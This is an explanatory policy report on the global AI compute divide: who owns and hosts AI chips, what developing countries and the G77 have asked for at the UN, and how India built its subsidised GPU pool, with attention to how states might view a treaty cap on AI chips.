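# What developing countries and middle powers want on AI computing power, and on what terms they might accept limits on AI chips

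## What is the AI compute divide, and who is on which side of it?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The compute divide is the gap between states with ready access to large amounts of it and states without. A handful of American companies own most of the world's supply, Chinese companies own a much smaller share, and most other countries have very little. Developing countries have raised the issue at the United Nations, and several mid-sized economies are spending public money to build up their own supply. The divide also affects proposals for a treaty capping the number of AI chips a state may hold, because a cap would affect a state with millions of chips differently from one with a few thousand.

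### Chips, training runs and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a design that began in video games) and Google's TPUs. A modern AI model's work is nearly all multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip can do many of these multiplications at once. To decide whether an unfamiliar processor counted as an AI chip, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for circuits dedicated to this kind of multiplication, support for the short number formats common in AI training, and memory fast enough to keep the circuits supplied.

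Training is the process that produces a model. The developer runs an enormous amount of text or other data through it, measures how far each prediction misses, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error, and repeats. One leading chip performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, which is far too slow for training on this scale. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the most powerful system that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, had 200,000 chips. A single chip would need about 55,000 years to do the work that all of them could do in 100 days. Developers therefore split the work among many thousands of chips, usually on one site, with fast links so they can exchange results as they go.

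Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion and its power needs at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. They found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that trend continued, the largest system in 2030 would need two million chips and $200 billion of hardware, more than most national budgets could cover.

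Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per request than training one, and often works on older chips. So a country may have chips good enough to offer its citizens AI services but not to train a large model of its own.

Chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the company's flagship in 2023. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit relies on peak specifications and actual performance depends on the job, two stockpiles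 with the same total could perform differently in use. That imprecision is tolerable in a research database but would be much less so in a treaty.

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI computing power had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, and the chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Epoch's later ownership figures imply a total nearer 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

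### Where the chips are

The United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so their findings are not the official position of the UN or of any government.

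The panel took the shares from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Their data run to early 2025 and cover, by their own estimate, only 10–20% of world capacity, with especially thin coverage of Google's in-house chips. Pilz and colleagues still consider the overall distribution broadly representative, and a lead this large would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. The 10% for all other countries is less certain, too much so to divide among some 190 countries. The divide also does not simply separate rich countries from poor ones, since Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles.

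A team at Oxford asked instead where a customer can rent AI chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, went through the websites of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 and listed every "cloud region", meaning a cluster of data centres in one area. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

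- **Compute North:** the United States, China and 15 others, with chips suited to training large models (Nvidia's A100 or H100).
- **Compute South:** 13 countries with only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for running models than for training them.
- **Compute Desert:** every other country, with no AI chips for rent from these companies at all.

The census counts regions rather than chips, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. It found 27 AI-capable regions in China and 22 in the United States, but eight of the American regions offered the H100 and none of the Chinese ones did. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues generally agreed that American regions also held more chips of any given type, so a fuller count would probably show a larger American advantage. The census also left out Google's TPUs, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers.

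The same team's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the exercise with nine providers, covering about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the paper found AI cloud compute in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. Of 132 AI-capable hubs, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

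A cruder way to measure the divide is to count data centres. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, cite an industry directory that lists more than 4,400 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. A list that ranks China below Germany is a poor guide to AI capacity, because it counts a modest server hall the same as a huge site such as Colossus.

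### Who owns them, and who can use them

The location of AI chips determines which government can send inspectors, but ownership of the chips is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates each company's share by dividing estimated worldwide chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Together, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from an estimated 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%.

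That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found in China, since most Chinese-owned chips are probably there. Timing explains some of the difference, because China's share has been falling. The rest presumably comes from method, as one team sampled known sites and the other divided up sales. Epoch AI also excludes smuggled chips and any computing time that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. But Epoch's researchers doubt that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American companies. They also expect Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so domestic production will not close the gap soon either.

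The ownership data include very little about developing countries. Epoch sorts chips by company, with China as the only national category, and places a significant minority of the world's stock under "Other". It gives no figure for the number of chips that Indian or Nigerian owners hold.

Data centres are often run by foreign companies. American firms run 87 AI hubs worldwide, though only 26 hubs are in the United States, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Domestic operators accounted for only 11% of total value. These are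 rough estimates, because the paper uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Even so, a data centre inside a country's borders may well be controlled by a foreign company and, through it, be subject to a foreign government's laws.

The chips have even fewer suppliers. The United Nations panel lists three steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML of the Netherlands in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing those chips, and Nvidia in designing chips for AI. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid access to AI models, the top three companies hold over 60% of each market. A government that owns its data centre and staffs it with its own citizens still has to buy from this supply chain.

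Organizations can also use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A university in Nairobi could in principle rent chips in Europe too, if it had the money and the seller was willing. Researchers have barely begun to measure who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, covers five frontier developers, and use by everyone else remains largely unmeasured.

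Renting also leaves the customer dependent on the supplier. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. It therefore describes the AI divide as a gap in the capacity to influence AI as well as in access to it, and counts skilled people and competent public institutions alongside infrastructure. Model production is about as concentrated as the hardware. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The panel also cites a finding by UN Trade and Development that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

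In the poorest countries, lack of internet access may be a more immediate obstacle than lack of chips, because chips would do little for people who cannot get online. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunications agency that put internet access at 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide.

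### Which states are on the far side

States with few chips go by several overlapping names. The *Global South* is a loose political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, define it as the countries outside the core of AI production and rule-making, which otherwise differ greatly in capabilities and needs. They do not expect these countries to act as a bloc, and think cooperation on particular issues, such as the affordability of compute, is more likely. Okolo and Raji's term "Global Majority" covers much the same countries but emphasises histories of marginalisation more.

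The *G77 and China* is the developing countries' negotiating group at the United Nations. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. It speaks jointly with China, so the second-largest holder of AI compute negotiates alongside states that have none.

A *middle power* is a state with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats AI superpowers, middle powers and developing countries as three separate groups, but some of the most important states fit more than one.

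| State | G77 member | Global South | Middle power | AI chips for rent, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 regions, one with A100s (Compute North) |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 region, V100s only (Compute South) |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | None (Compute Desert) |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | 4 regions, one with A100s (Compute North) |

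India was the only Global South country that Lehdonvirta and colleagues placed in the Compute North. South Korea helped found the G77 and left in the 1990s, after joining the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The Emirates' place in the Compute Desert is a poor measure of its access to chips, because the census did not count private and state-owned clusters and a wealthy government has other ways to obtain chips. Cai and Guan group the Emirates with India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as states that want their own technology and rules, and separate them from most African Union members, whose first concern is development. A state's negotiating group is therefore a weak guide to how many chips it has, and probably to what it would want from a treaty.

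### The terms of a possible limit

A *stockpile limit* is a treaty rule that caps how many AI chips a state, or the companies in it, may hold. Such a rule would probably start from a *baseline*, the number of chips a state declares it holds when the limit takes effect. Most countries have no reliable public figure for this today. *Grandfathering* means letting holders keep the chips they had before the limit took effect. If a limit had taken effect at the end of 2025, grandfathering would have let one company, Google, keep about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's figures.

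*Incumbents* are states that hold many chips when a limit is agreed, and *latecomers* are states that hold few. *Differentiated treatment* means treaty terms that give some parties lighter, later or better-funded duties than others, such as a longer deadline for poor countries or money to help them comply.

No treaty limits AI chips, so governments have never had to set out their terms for joining one. Researchers have proposed limits, but Chatham House notes that AI governance remains largely voluntary and that the UN's current process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Any account of what governments would demand in return for accepting a chip limit is therefore partly inferred from their requests, their spending and the concessions they won in earlier treaties.

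## What have developing countries asked for at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, developing countries have asked for affordable access to compute, money to build their own, technology on favourable terms, and a real say in how the world governs AI. Since 2024 they have gained a scientific panel, a yearly discussion open to every country, and a plan for a global AI fund, which had not been set up as of July 2026.

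### The Advisory Body's proposals

Much of the UN's language on compute comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the body, which began work in October 2023, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its members served in a personal capacity and the report reflects a majority consensus, so it does not bind any government.

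The members reported that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. These figures come from a public ranking of supercomputers, not a count of AI clusters, and the members conceded in a footnote that most of the machines have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. The members also cannot have counted China as a developing country, since it has many large clusters. The general picture still fits the better data on AI chips.

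The body's members knew of one company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run using rented chips. They wrote that owning the chips would have cost many times less. The body also asked experts what holds poorer countries back. The 70 or so who answered rated lack of compute 4.44 out of 5 for importance, almost level with poor technological and communications infrastructure (4.46) and slightly above shortages of skills and data.

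Two of the body's seven recommendations would supply compute. The first is a *capacity development network* of UN-affiliated centres, ideally with one or two in each region. Some centres would host computing clusters, and a small AI office inside the UN would help broker access to them. A researcher with a public-interest project and no chips available locally could book time on a machine elsewhere. The members thought that existing machines could provide some of this time, because owners build clusters for peak demand, which leaves part of the capacity idle at other times. They saw two obstacles: different kinds of hardware do not easily work together, and urgent jobs such as weather forecasting must keep their priority.

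The members took CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Its member states fund it jointly because none of them could easily afford such equipment alone. CERN's main machines are on one site, but the body wanted a "distributed-CERN" spread across many states and regions, and said that the network should not concentrate hardware. A scattered network of modest clusters would be better suited to small models and to adapting models that others have already trained than to the largest training runs, which depend on fast links between chips.

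The second recommendation, a *global fund for AI*, would pay for part of this. It would collect money from governments, companies and philanthropists, and in-kind contributions such as discounted computing time. Some of the fund would go to shared computing for developers whose countries have neither the local capacity nor the means to buy it. The body gave the example of a shared facility for training small and medium-sized models, perhaps to advise farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards the running costs.

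The members wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", a phrase Guterres later used. They did not intend it to guarantee access to advanced compute, which they said even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire. Even if every country reached the minimum, the gap between the top and the bottom could keep growing. The body did not recommend a stockpile limit, which would restrict those with the most chips. The closest its members came was a footnote suggesting that governments might debate bans on "uncontainable or uncontrollable" AI systems.

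They also decided against recommending an international AI agency. In their consultations, they found that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation, and they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. A limit on chips would need those powers. The members wrote that governments might have to consider such an institution if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

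### From a proposal to a $3 billion target

In June 2024, before the body finished its work, China and 27 other states, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, proposed *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted that year as resolution 78/311. The Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide and encouraged developed countries to share knowledge and technology. The sponsors' draft covers only non-military AI, does not mention computing power and does not require anyone to provide funding.

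In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. The Advisory Body had recommended that governments create a fund, but they instead asked Guterres to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account. *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations web page for tracking the Compact, now lists this request as "completed" because Guterres submitted his report, though no one had to contribute money to complete it.

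The Compact also led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue is a forum where governments and others share experience and discuss cooperation. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists "closing the digital divides between and within countries" among the Dialogue's stated aims.

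Kenya represented the developing countries in the eight months of negotiations over the resolution. When the Assembly adopted it in August 2025, the Group of 77 and China (2025) joined the consensus but warned other governments not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to compromise on its core priorities, the first of which was "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions".

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) is the most detailed plan the UN has produced for supplying compute to poor countries. He sorted countries into five tiers, partly by the compute available to them.

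| Tier | Name | Compute at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Very little, with unreliable electricity and internet |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government institutions |
| 2 | AI ready | Mid-scale resources, such as national data centres |
| 3 | AI-enabled | National platforms and access to advanced cloud systems |
| 4 | AI developers | Significant domestic compute, used to develop large models |

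The fund would mainly help countries climb from tier 0 to tier 1. Private investors see too little return there, so Guterres suggested that governments, aid or philanthropy pay for a small amount of local compute to start with, topped up with cloud services. His target was a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning a national strategy and enough skills, compute, data and models for a country to try out uses of AI and take a meaningful part in international talks on governing it. He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years.

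Those sums are large for a UN fund but small by the standards of AI spending. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 chips, less than half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, even if the fund spent nothing on training, data or electricity. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. Guterres never planned to split the money equally among them, but an equal split would give each about $33 million, less than half the price of the training run that the Advisory Body described. A few million dollars' worth of chips could be very useful to a university that has none, but no plausible version of this fund would noticeably change who holds the world's compute.

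All of the money would come from voluntary sources. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core, and Guterres suggested several ways to add to it:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the top rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions.
- Donors could make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, against which the fund would sell bonds to investors and so have the money at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years in this way.
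- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if its government invested the same amount in AI capacity.
- Companies could offer compute credits, or prepaid time on their machines, at or below the market price in exchange for access to new markets and talent.

Guterres compared the first idea, donations from technology companies, to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But passengers have to pay the ticket charge, while the companies could stop donating. The bonds need donors willing to bind themselves for a decade or more. Compute credits are probably the easiest to obtain, since cloud companies already use them to attract customers, but the recipient would be running its work on a foreign company's machines.

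In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his earlier range, at the AI summit in India that produced the New Delhi Declaration. The fund would give developing countries basic capacity in "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems", according to his speech in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

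No total for pledges or payments appears to be public. Developing countries' own remarks are the best evidence that little has happened. In April 2026 the Group of 77 and China (2026) complained that the fund was missing from the plan for the Global Dialogue. In July the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) still referred to "the proposed Global Fund on AI" and urged governments to establish it. Developing countries set up the South Centre to advise them in international negotiations, so this policy organisation would have had good reason to welcome a fund that was paying out.

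Other donors have announced larger sums, but according to the United Nations report, some of these announcements do not make clear where the money would come from. Most existing funds also serve only one country or region. Guterres warned that even if a proposed African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

### What the G77 wants

The G77 set out its position in seven statements between August 2025 and July 2026. Each represents more than 130 governments, so the wording is cautious and the demands are seldom precise. But some demands recur in almost every statement, and a few phrases are stronger than is usual in diplomatic statements.

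The fullest statement on compute is the one Uruguay delivered for the Group of 77 and China (2026) on 8 May 2026. The group called for better access to data, computing resources, AI models and digital public goods, and said that this access must be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". Most members could not afford a large cluster at today's prices. Non-discrimination matters even to rich members, because a seller or its government can refuse to supply them. The group named no price, quantity or deadline, and it has never asked for a particular number of chips or share of the world's supply.

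The Group of 77 and China wants more than access. Developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies", it said in the same statement. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, the Group of 77 and China (2025) had spoken of fostering "technological autonomy", and in January 2026 the Group of 77 and China (2026) wanted developing countries to be able to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". Cheap time on an American or Chinese cloud would make compute affordable but leave these countries just as dependent on foreign providers. The group has not said whether it would put affordable access or autonomy first, and its members would probably disagree.

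Developing countries have long asked for technology transfer, meaning the sharing of equipment, designs and know-how, and the argument is usually over the terms. In its 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly encouraged transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse or to charge the full price. On 8 May 2026, the Group of 77 and China (G77) asked for "fair and equitable terms". Five days later, it asked for "concessional and preferential terms", meaning better terms than a commercial buyer would get (Group of 77 and China, 2026). The South Centre went furthest, saying that technology transfer "should be mandated".

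Mandating technology transfer would be difficult because private companies own most of the relevant technology, and governments would have to compel or pay them to share it. The G77 also did not say which technology it meant. Blueprints for an advanced chip are of little use to a country without a chip industry, while help with running a data centre, or a model that local developers can download and modify, could be useful straight away. The South Centre's list includes open-source AI, partly as a way to avoid dependence on a single supplier.

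The group's requests on finance have become more modest. On 8 May it asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible financial resources" and reminded richer countries of their existing promises on development finance. In Geneva in July, however, the Group of 77 and China (2026) made it a priority to put Guterres's voluntary funding options into operation, although voluntary funding is seldom predictable. The group may have decided that a modest fund was better than continuing to argue for an obligation that donors would not accept.

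Another recurring term is *policy space*, which means a government's freedom to choose its own policies without international rules removing options. The Group of 77 and China (G77) wants AI governance to respect policy space, national sovereignty and development priorities. On 8 May it said that governance frameworks should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". On 13 May it said there was "no one-size-fits-all model for AI governance" and objected to standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement.

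Taken literally, that last phrase would be hard to reconcile with any limit on chips. A cap set far above what a country owns would not constrain it for years, but its government would still be giving up the option to exceed the cap later. The group has also said what would make rules easier to accept. In July it endorsed transparency, accountability and human oversight, and said "concrete support" must accompany these principles so that every country can implement them. This comes close to asking for differentiated treatment, though the group was discussing general principles rather than a treaty.

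The demand most directly relevant to chips concerns trade restrictions. In April the Group of 77 and China asked for the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to develop AI. The UN usually uses that term for sanctions that a state or group of states imposes without the Security Council's authority. On 8 May the group widened the complaint to all measures that restrict technology flows or unduly constrain access to knowledge and finance. It said such measures risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined".

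The group did not name a country or a particular measure. It probably meant American export controls on AI chips, and China, their main target, speaks jointly with the group. The group asked only for an examination, a much milder request than an end to the controls, perhaps because the controls hurt some members more than others.

A treaty limit would also restrict technology flows, since a state at its cap could import no more chips. The G77 might still distinguish a limit its members had negotiated from one that others had imposed on them. On 8 May it called any approach that sidelines multilateral processes or excludes most of the world's population "neither sustainable nor acceptable". A limit that a few chip-producing states agreed among themselves and enforced through their exports would be such an approach. A limit that the UN's members negotiated together would avoid this objection,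 though the complaint about access would remain.

The group also wants the UN to address the environmental costs of AI, which it says the Dialogue's themes left out. It named electricity, water and the mining of critical minerals, and asked that the Global South not bear a disproportionate share of these costs. This conflicts somewhat with its other requests, because a country that builds its own data centres also has to meet their demand for power and water. Many of the minerals come from developing countries, whether or not those countries have any chips. This could give some of them bargaining power, but the G77 does not threaten to use it in its statements.

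### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The more than 3,000 participants included delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The turnout was an achievement for the G77, because it had asked for travel support for developing countries and a timetable without overlapping sessions, which small delegations cannot cover.

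The Group of 77 and China set out four priorities: permanent support for capacity-building, working finance, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination among UN bodies. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said success would be measured by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. Its statement listed computing capacity as one of several gaps. The language was milder than in May, as the group asked for technology transfer without specifying terms and did not mention restrictions on technology flows. This need not mean that the group has dropped those demands, because an opening statement at a large public meeting is a natural place to be conciliatory.

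The South Centre made more requests, and they were more specific. It wanted developing countries to control how others use their national data to train AI, and to benefit from that use. It also wanted them to have a substantive role in setting standards and safety approaches, and funding for institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". This last request may matter more to a future limit on AI chips than its place in a long list suggests, because a state without such institutions would have trouble checking whether others were complying with an AI treaty.

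Not everyone at the Dialogue thought poorer countries should try to match the leaders' hardware. *AI opportunities and implications*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of one session, records Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, saying that middle- and low-income economies "can't even aspire" to do AI as the big economies do, and that rich countries could not keep it up either. He argued for smaller systems that suit local languages and needs, and for new ways of supplying energy and water. If many governments came to share his view, a cap on very large stockpiles would require them to give up little. But his argument was about affordability, and he did not suggest that poorer countries should promise to keep their systems small.

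The Dialogue ended without a negotiated agreement. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary identifying four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. One is that persistent gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" are essential. The co-chairs also found agreement that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and that no government, company or institution can govern it alone. The remaining area is human rights, particularly the protection of children.

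This gives wide backing to the developing countries' view of the problem but does not meet their terms, because the four areas include no sum of money, fund, preferential treatment or commitment on export restrictions. The summary is the co-chairs' account of a discussion, and governments did not sign it. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

Chatham House thinks smaller groups could move faster. It suggests "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool their computing resources, infrastructure and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Pooling lets several countries share a computer that none of them could afford or fully use alone. It helps little if all the partners are short of chips, and they still have to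 buy from the same few suppliers.

The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN's COP31 climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, calls inclusive access to computing capacity, finance, data and skills "essential" if all countries are to use AI for climate action. The pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

### No request for a cap, and no rejection of one

None of the seven G77 statements mentions limits on AI chips, the size of training runs or the pace of AI development. The South Centre's statement does not mention them either.

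The silence on chip limits is weak evidence of how these governments would respond to them. Governments had already fixed the themes of the process the statements contributed to, and chip limits were not among them. The G77 had little reason to spend time negotiating a common view on a proposal that nobody had put to it. Its members' interests also differ. A country with hardly any chips might welcome a cap on the leaders, while one building large data centres might see the same cap as a threat.

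The group is not opposed to firm rules in general either. On 8 May the Group of 77 and China said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", which shows that it accepts the need for more than promises from companies. The passage is about bias, lack of transparency, surveillance and manipulation, so it does not amount to support for a treaty on computing power. On 13 May the group also expressed concern about the concentration of AI capabilities in a few countries and corporations. A limit on stockpiles would be one way to reduce that concentration, but the group proposed accountability for companies and more capacity for developing countries.

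The clearest statement on limits from a developing country came later, from Pakistan, a G77 member. At the General Assembly in September 2026, where governments spoke for themselves, Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as reported in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). At the same meeting, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is outside the G77, called for a UN convention on AI.

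Pakistan's position is the closest on record to conditional acceptance of limits. It accepts that the leaders in AI might slow down, but objects to any arrangement that would keep everyone else out. This is only one government's view, however, and slowing AI development is not the same as capping chips. Companies could delay new models while still buying chips, or stop buying chips and keep training on the ones they have. Pakistan also did not define gatekeeping. Grandfathering existing chips would probably count if latecomers then needed permission to catch up.

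## What does India want, and what has it built?

India wants affordable access to AI resources for developing countries and an AI industry of its own. It has assembled a pool of more than 38,000 AI chips, which private companies own and the government subsidises. It used its AI summit in February 2026 to gather non-binding support for wider access. No Indian minister appears to have said publicly whether India would accept a treaty limit on chips.

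### A national pool of privately owned chips

The pool belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that India's cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion). The government set aside 44% of this for compute (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*). The mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs.

The government buys few chips itself. It invites companies to bid to supply computing time, and pays part of the bill when an approved user rents from them. Fourteen companies have bid successfully, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The main exception to this rental model is a machine that the government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi. The machine's performance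 is about 1.1 exaflops, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report on a minister's reply to parliament. That is roughly what 1,100 H100s can do, if the figure refers to the number format most common in AI training.

The pool grew quickly at first, then more slowly. The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 GPUs, and by May 2025 the total was 34,333, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) gives the last exact figure, 38,231 in March 2026.

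At the February summit the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). Telecomlive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* (2026) reported that orders for 40,000 more would follow. Added to the existing 38,000, these would have come close to the target of 100,000 by the end of 2026 given in Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026). But the pool still had just over 38,000 in July, according to the same article, and Digital India, a government website, gave the same figure on a page last updated in November. In October officials were describing a new round for 10,000.

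Spending has also fallen behind. The government cut the mission's budget for the financial year 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and budgeted ₹10 billion for the following year, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Including the small amount spent in the first year, the three-year total is less than a fifth of the five-year budget.

### How users get time on the chips, and what they pay

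Users apply through an online portal run by IndiaAI, the government unit in charge of the mission. They log in with a government digital identity, upload documents and wait for verification, then submit a request with a draft bill and the subsidy they want.

The portal is open to recognised startups with AI experience, small businesses, government bodies and established researchers, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent record. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic approval each month, and a committee reviews larger requests. Five thousand GPU-hours is eight chips running for 26 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one.

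Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The government pays 40% of that price for most eligible users, according to a ministerial reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The table applies that subsidy to the lowest bids that the Ministry of Electronics and IT published in May 2025.

| Chip | Lowest bid per hour, on demand | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
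| Nvidia L4, mainly for running models | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 |
| Nvidia B200, newer than the H100 | ₹323 | ₹194 |

The price officials usually quote, about ₹65 an hour, is an average across all the chips in the pool, including weak ones. The government's figure for an H100 is ₹92, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Vaishnaw put the world market rate at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or up to ₹259, in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. If his figure is for comparable chips, an H100 from the pool costs an Indian user around 40% of the market rate. More of the saving comes from the companies' low bids than from the subsidy, which helps explain why the companies later asked for better terms.

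The government can pay the whole computing bill for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. These developers receive most of the subsidy. The Takshashila Institution found that over 85% of the compute subsidy, then totalling more than ₹11 billion, had gone to Indian generative AI models. It describes this money as disbursed, but the government's revised estimates put the whole mission's spending to March 2026 at only about ₹8 billion, so some of the subsidy must have been promised but not yet paid.

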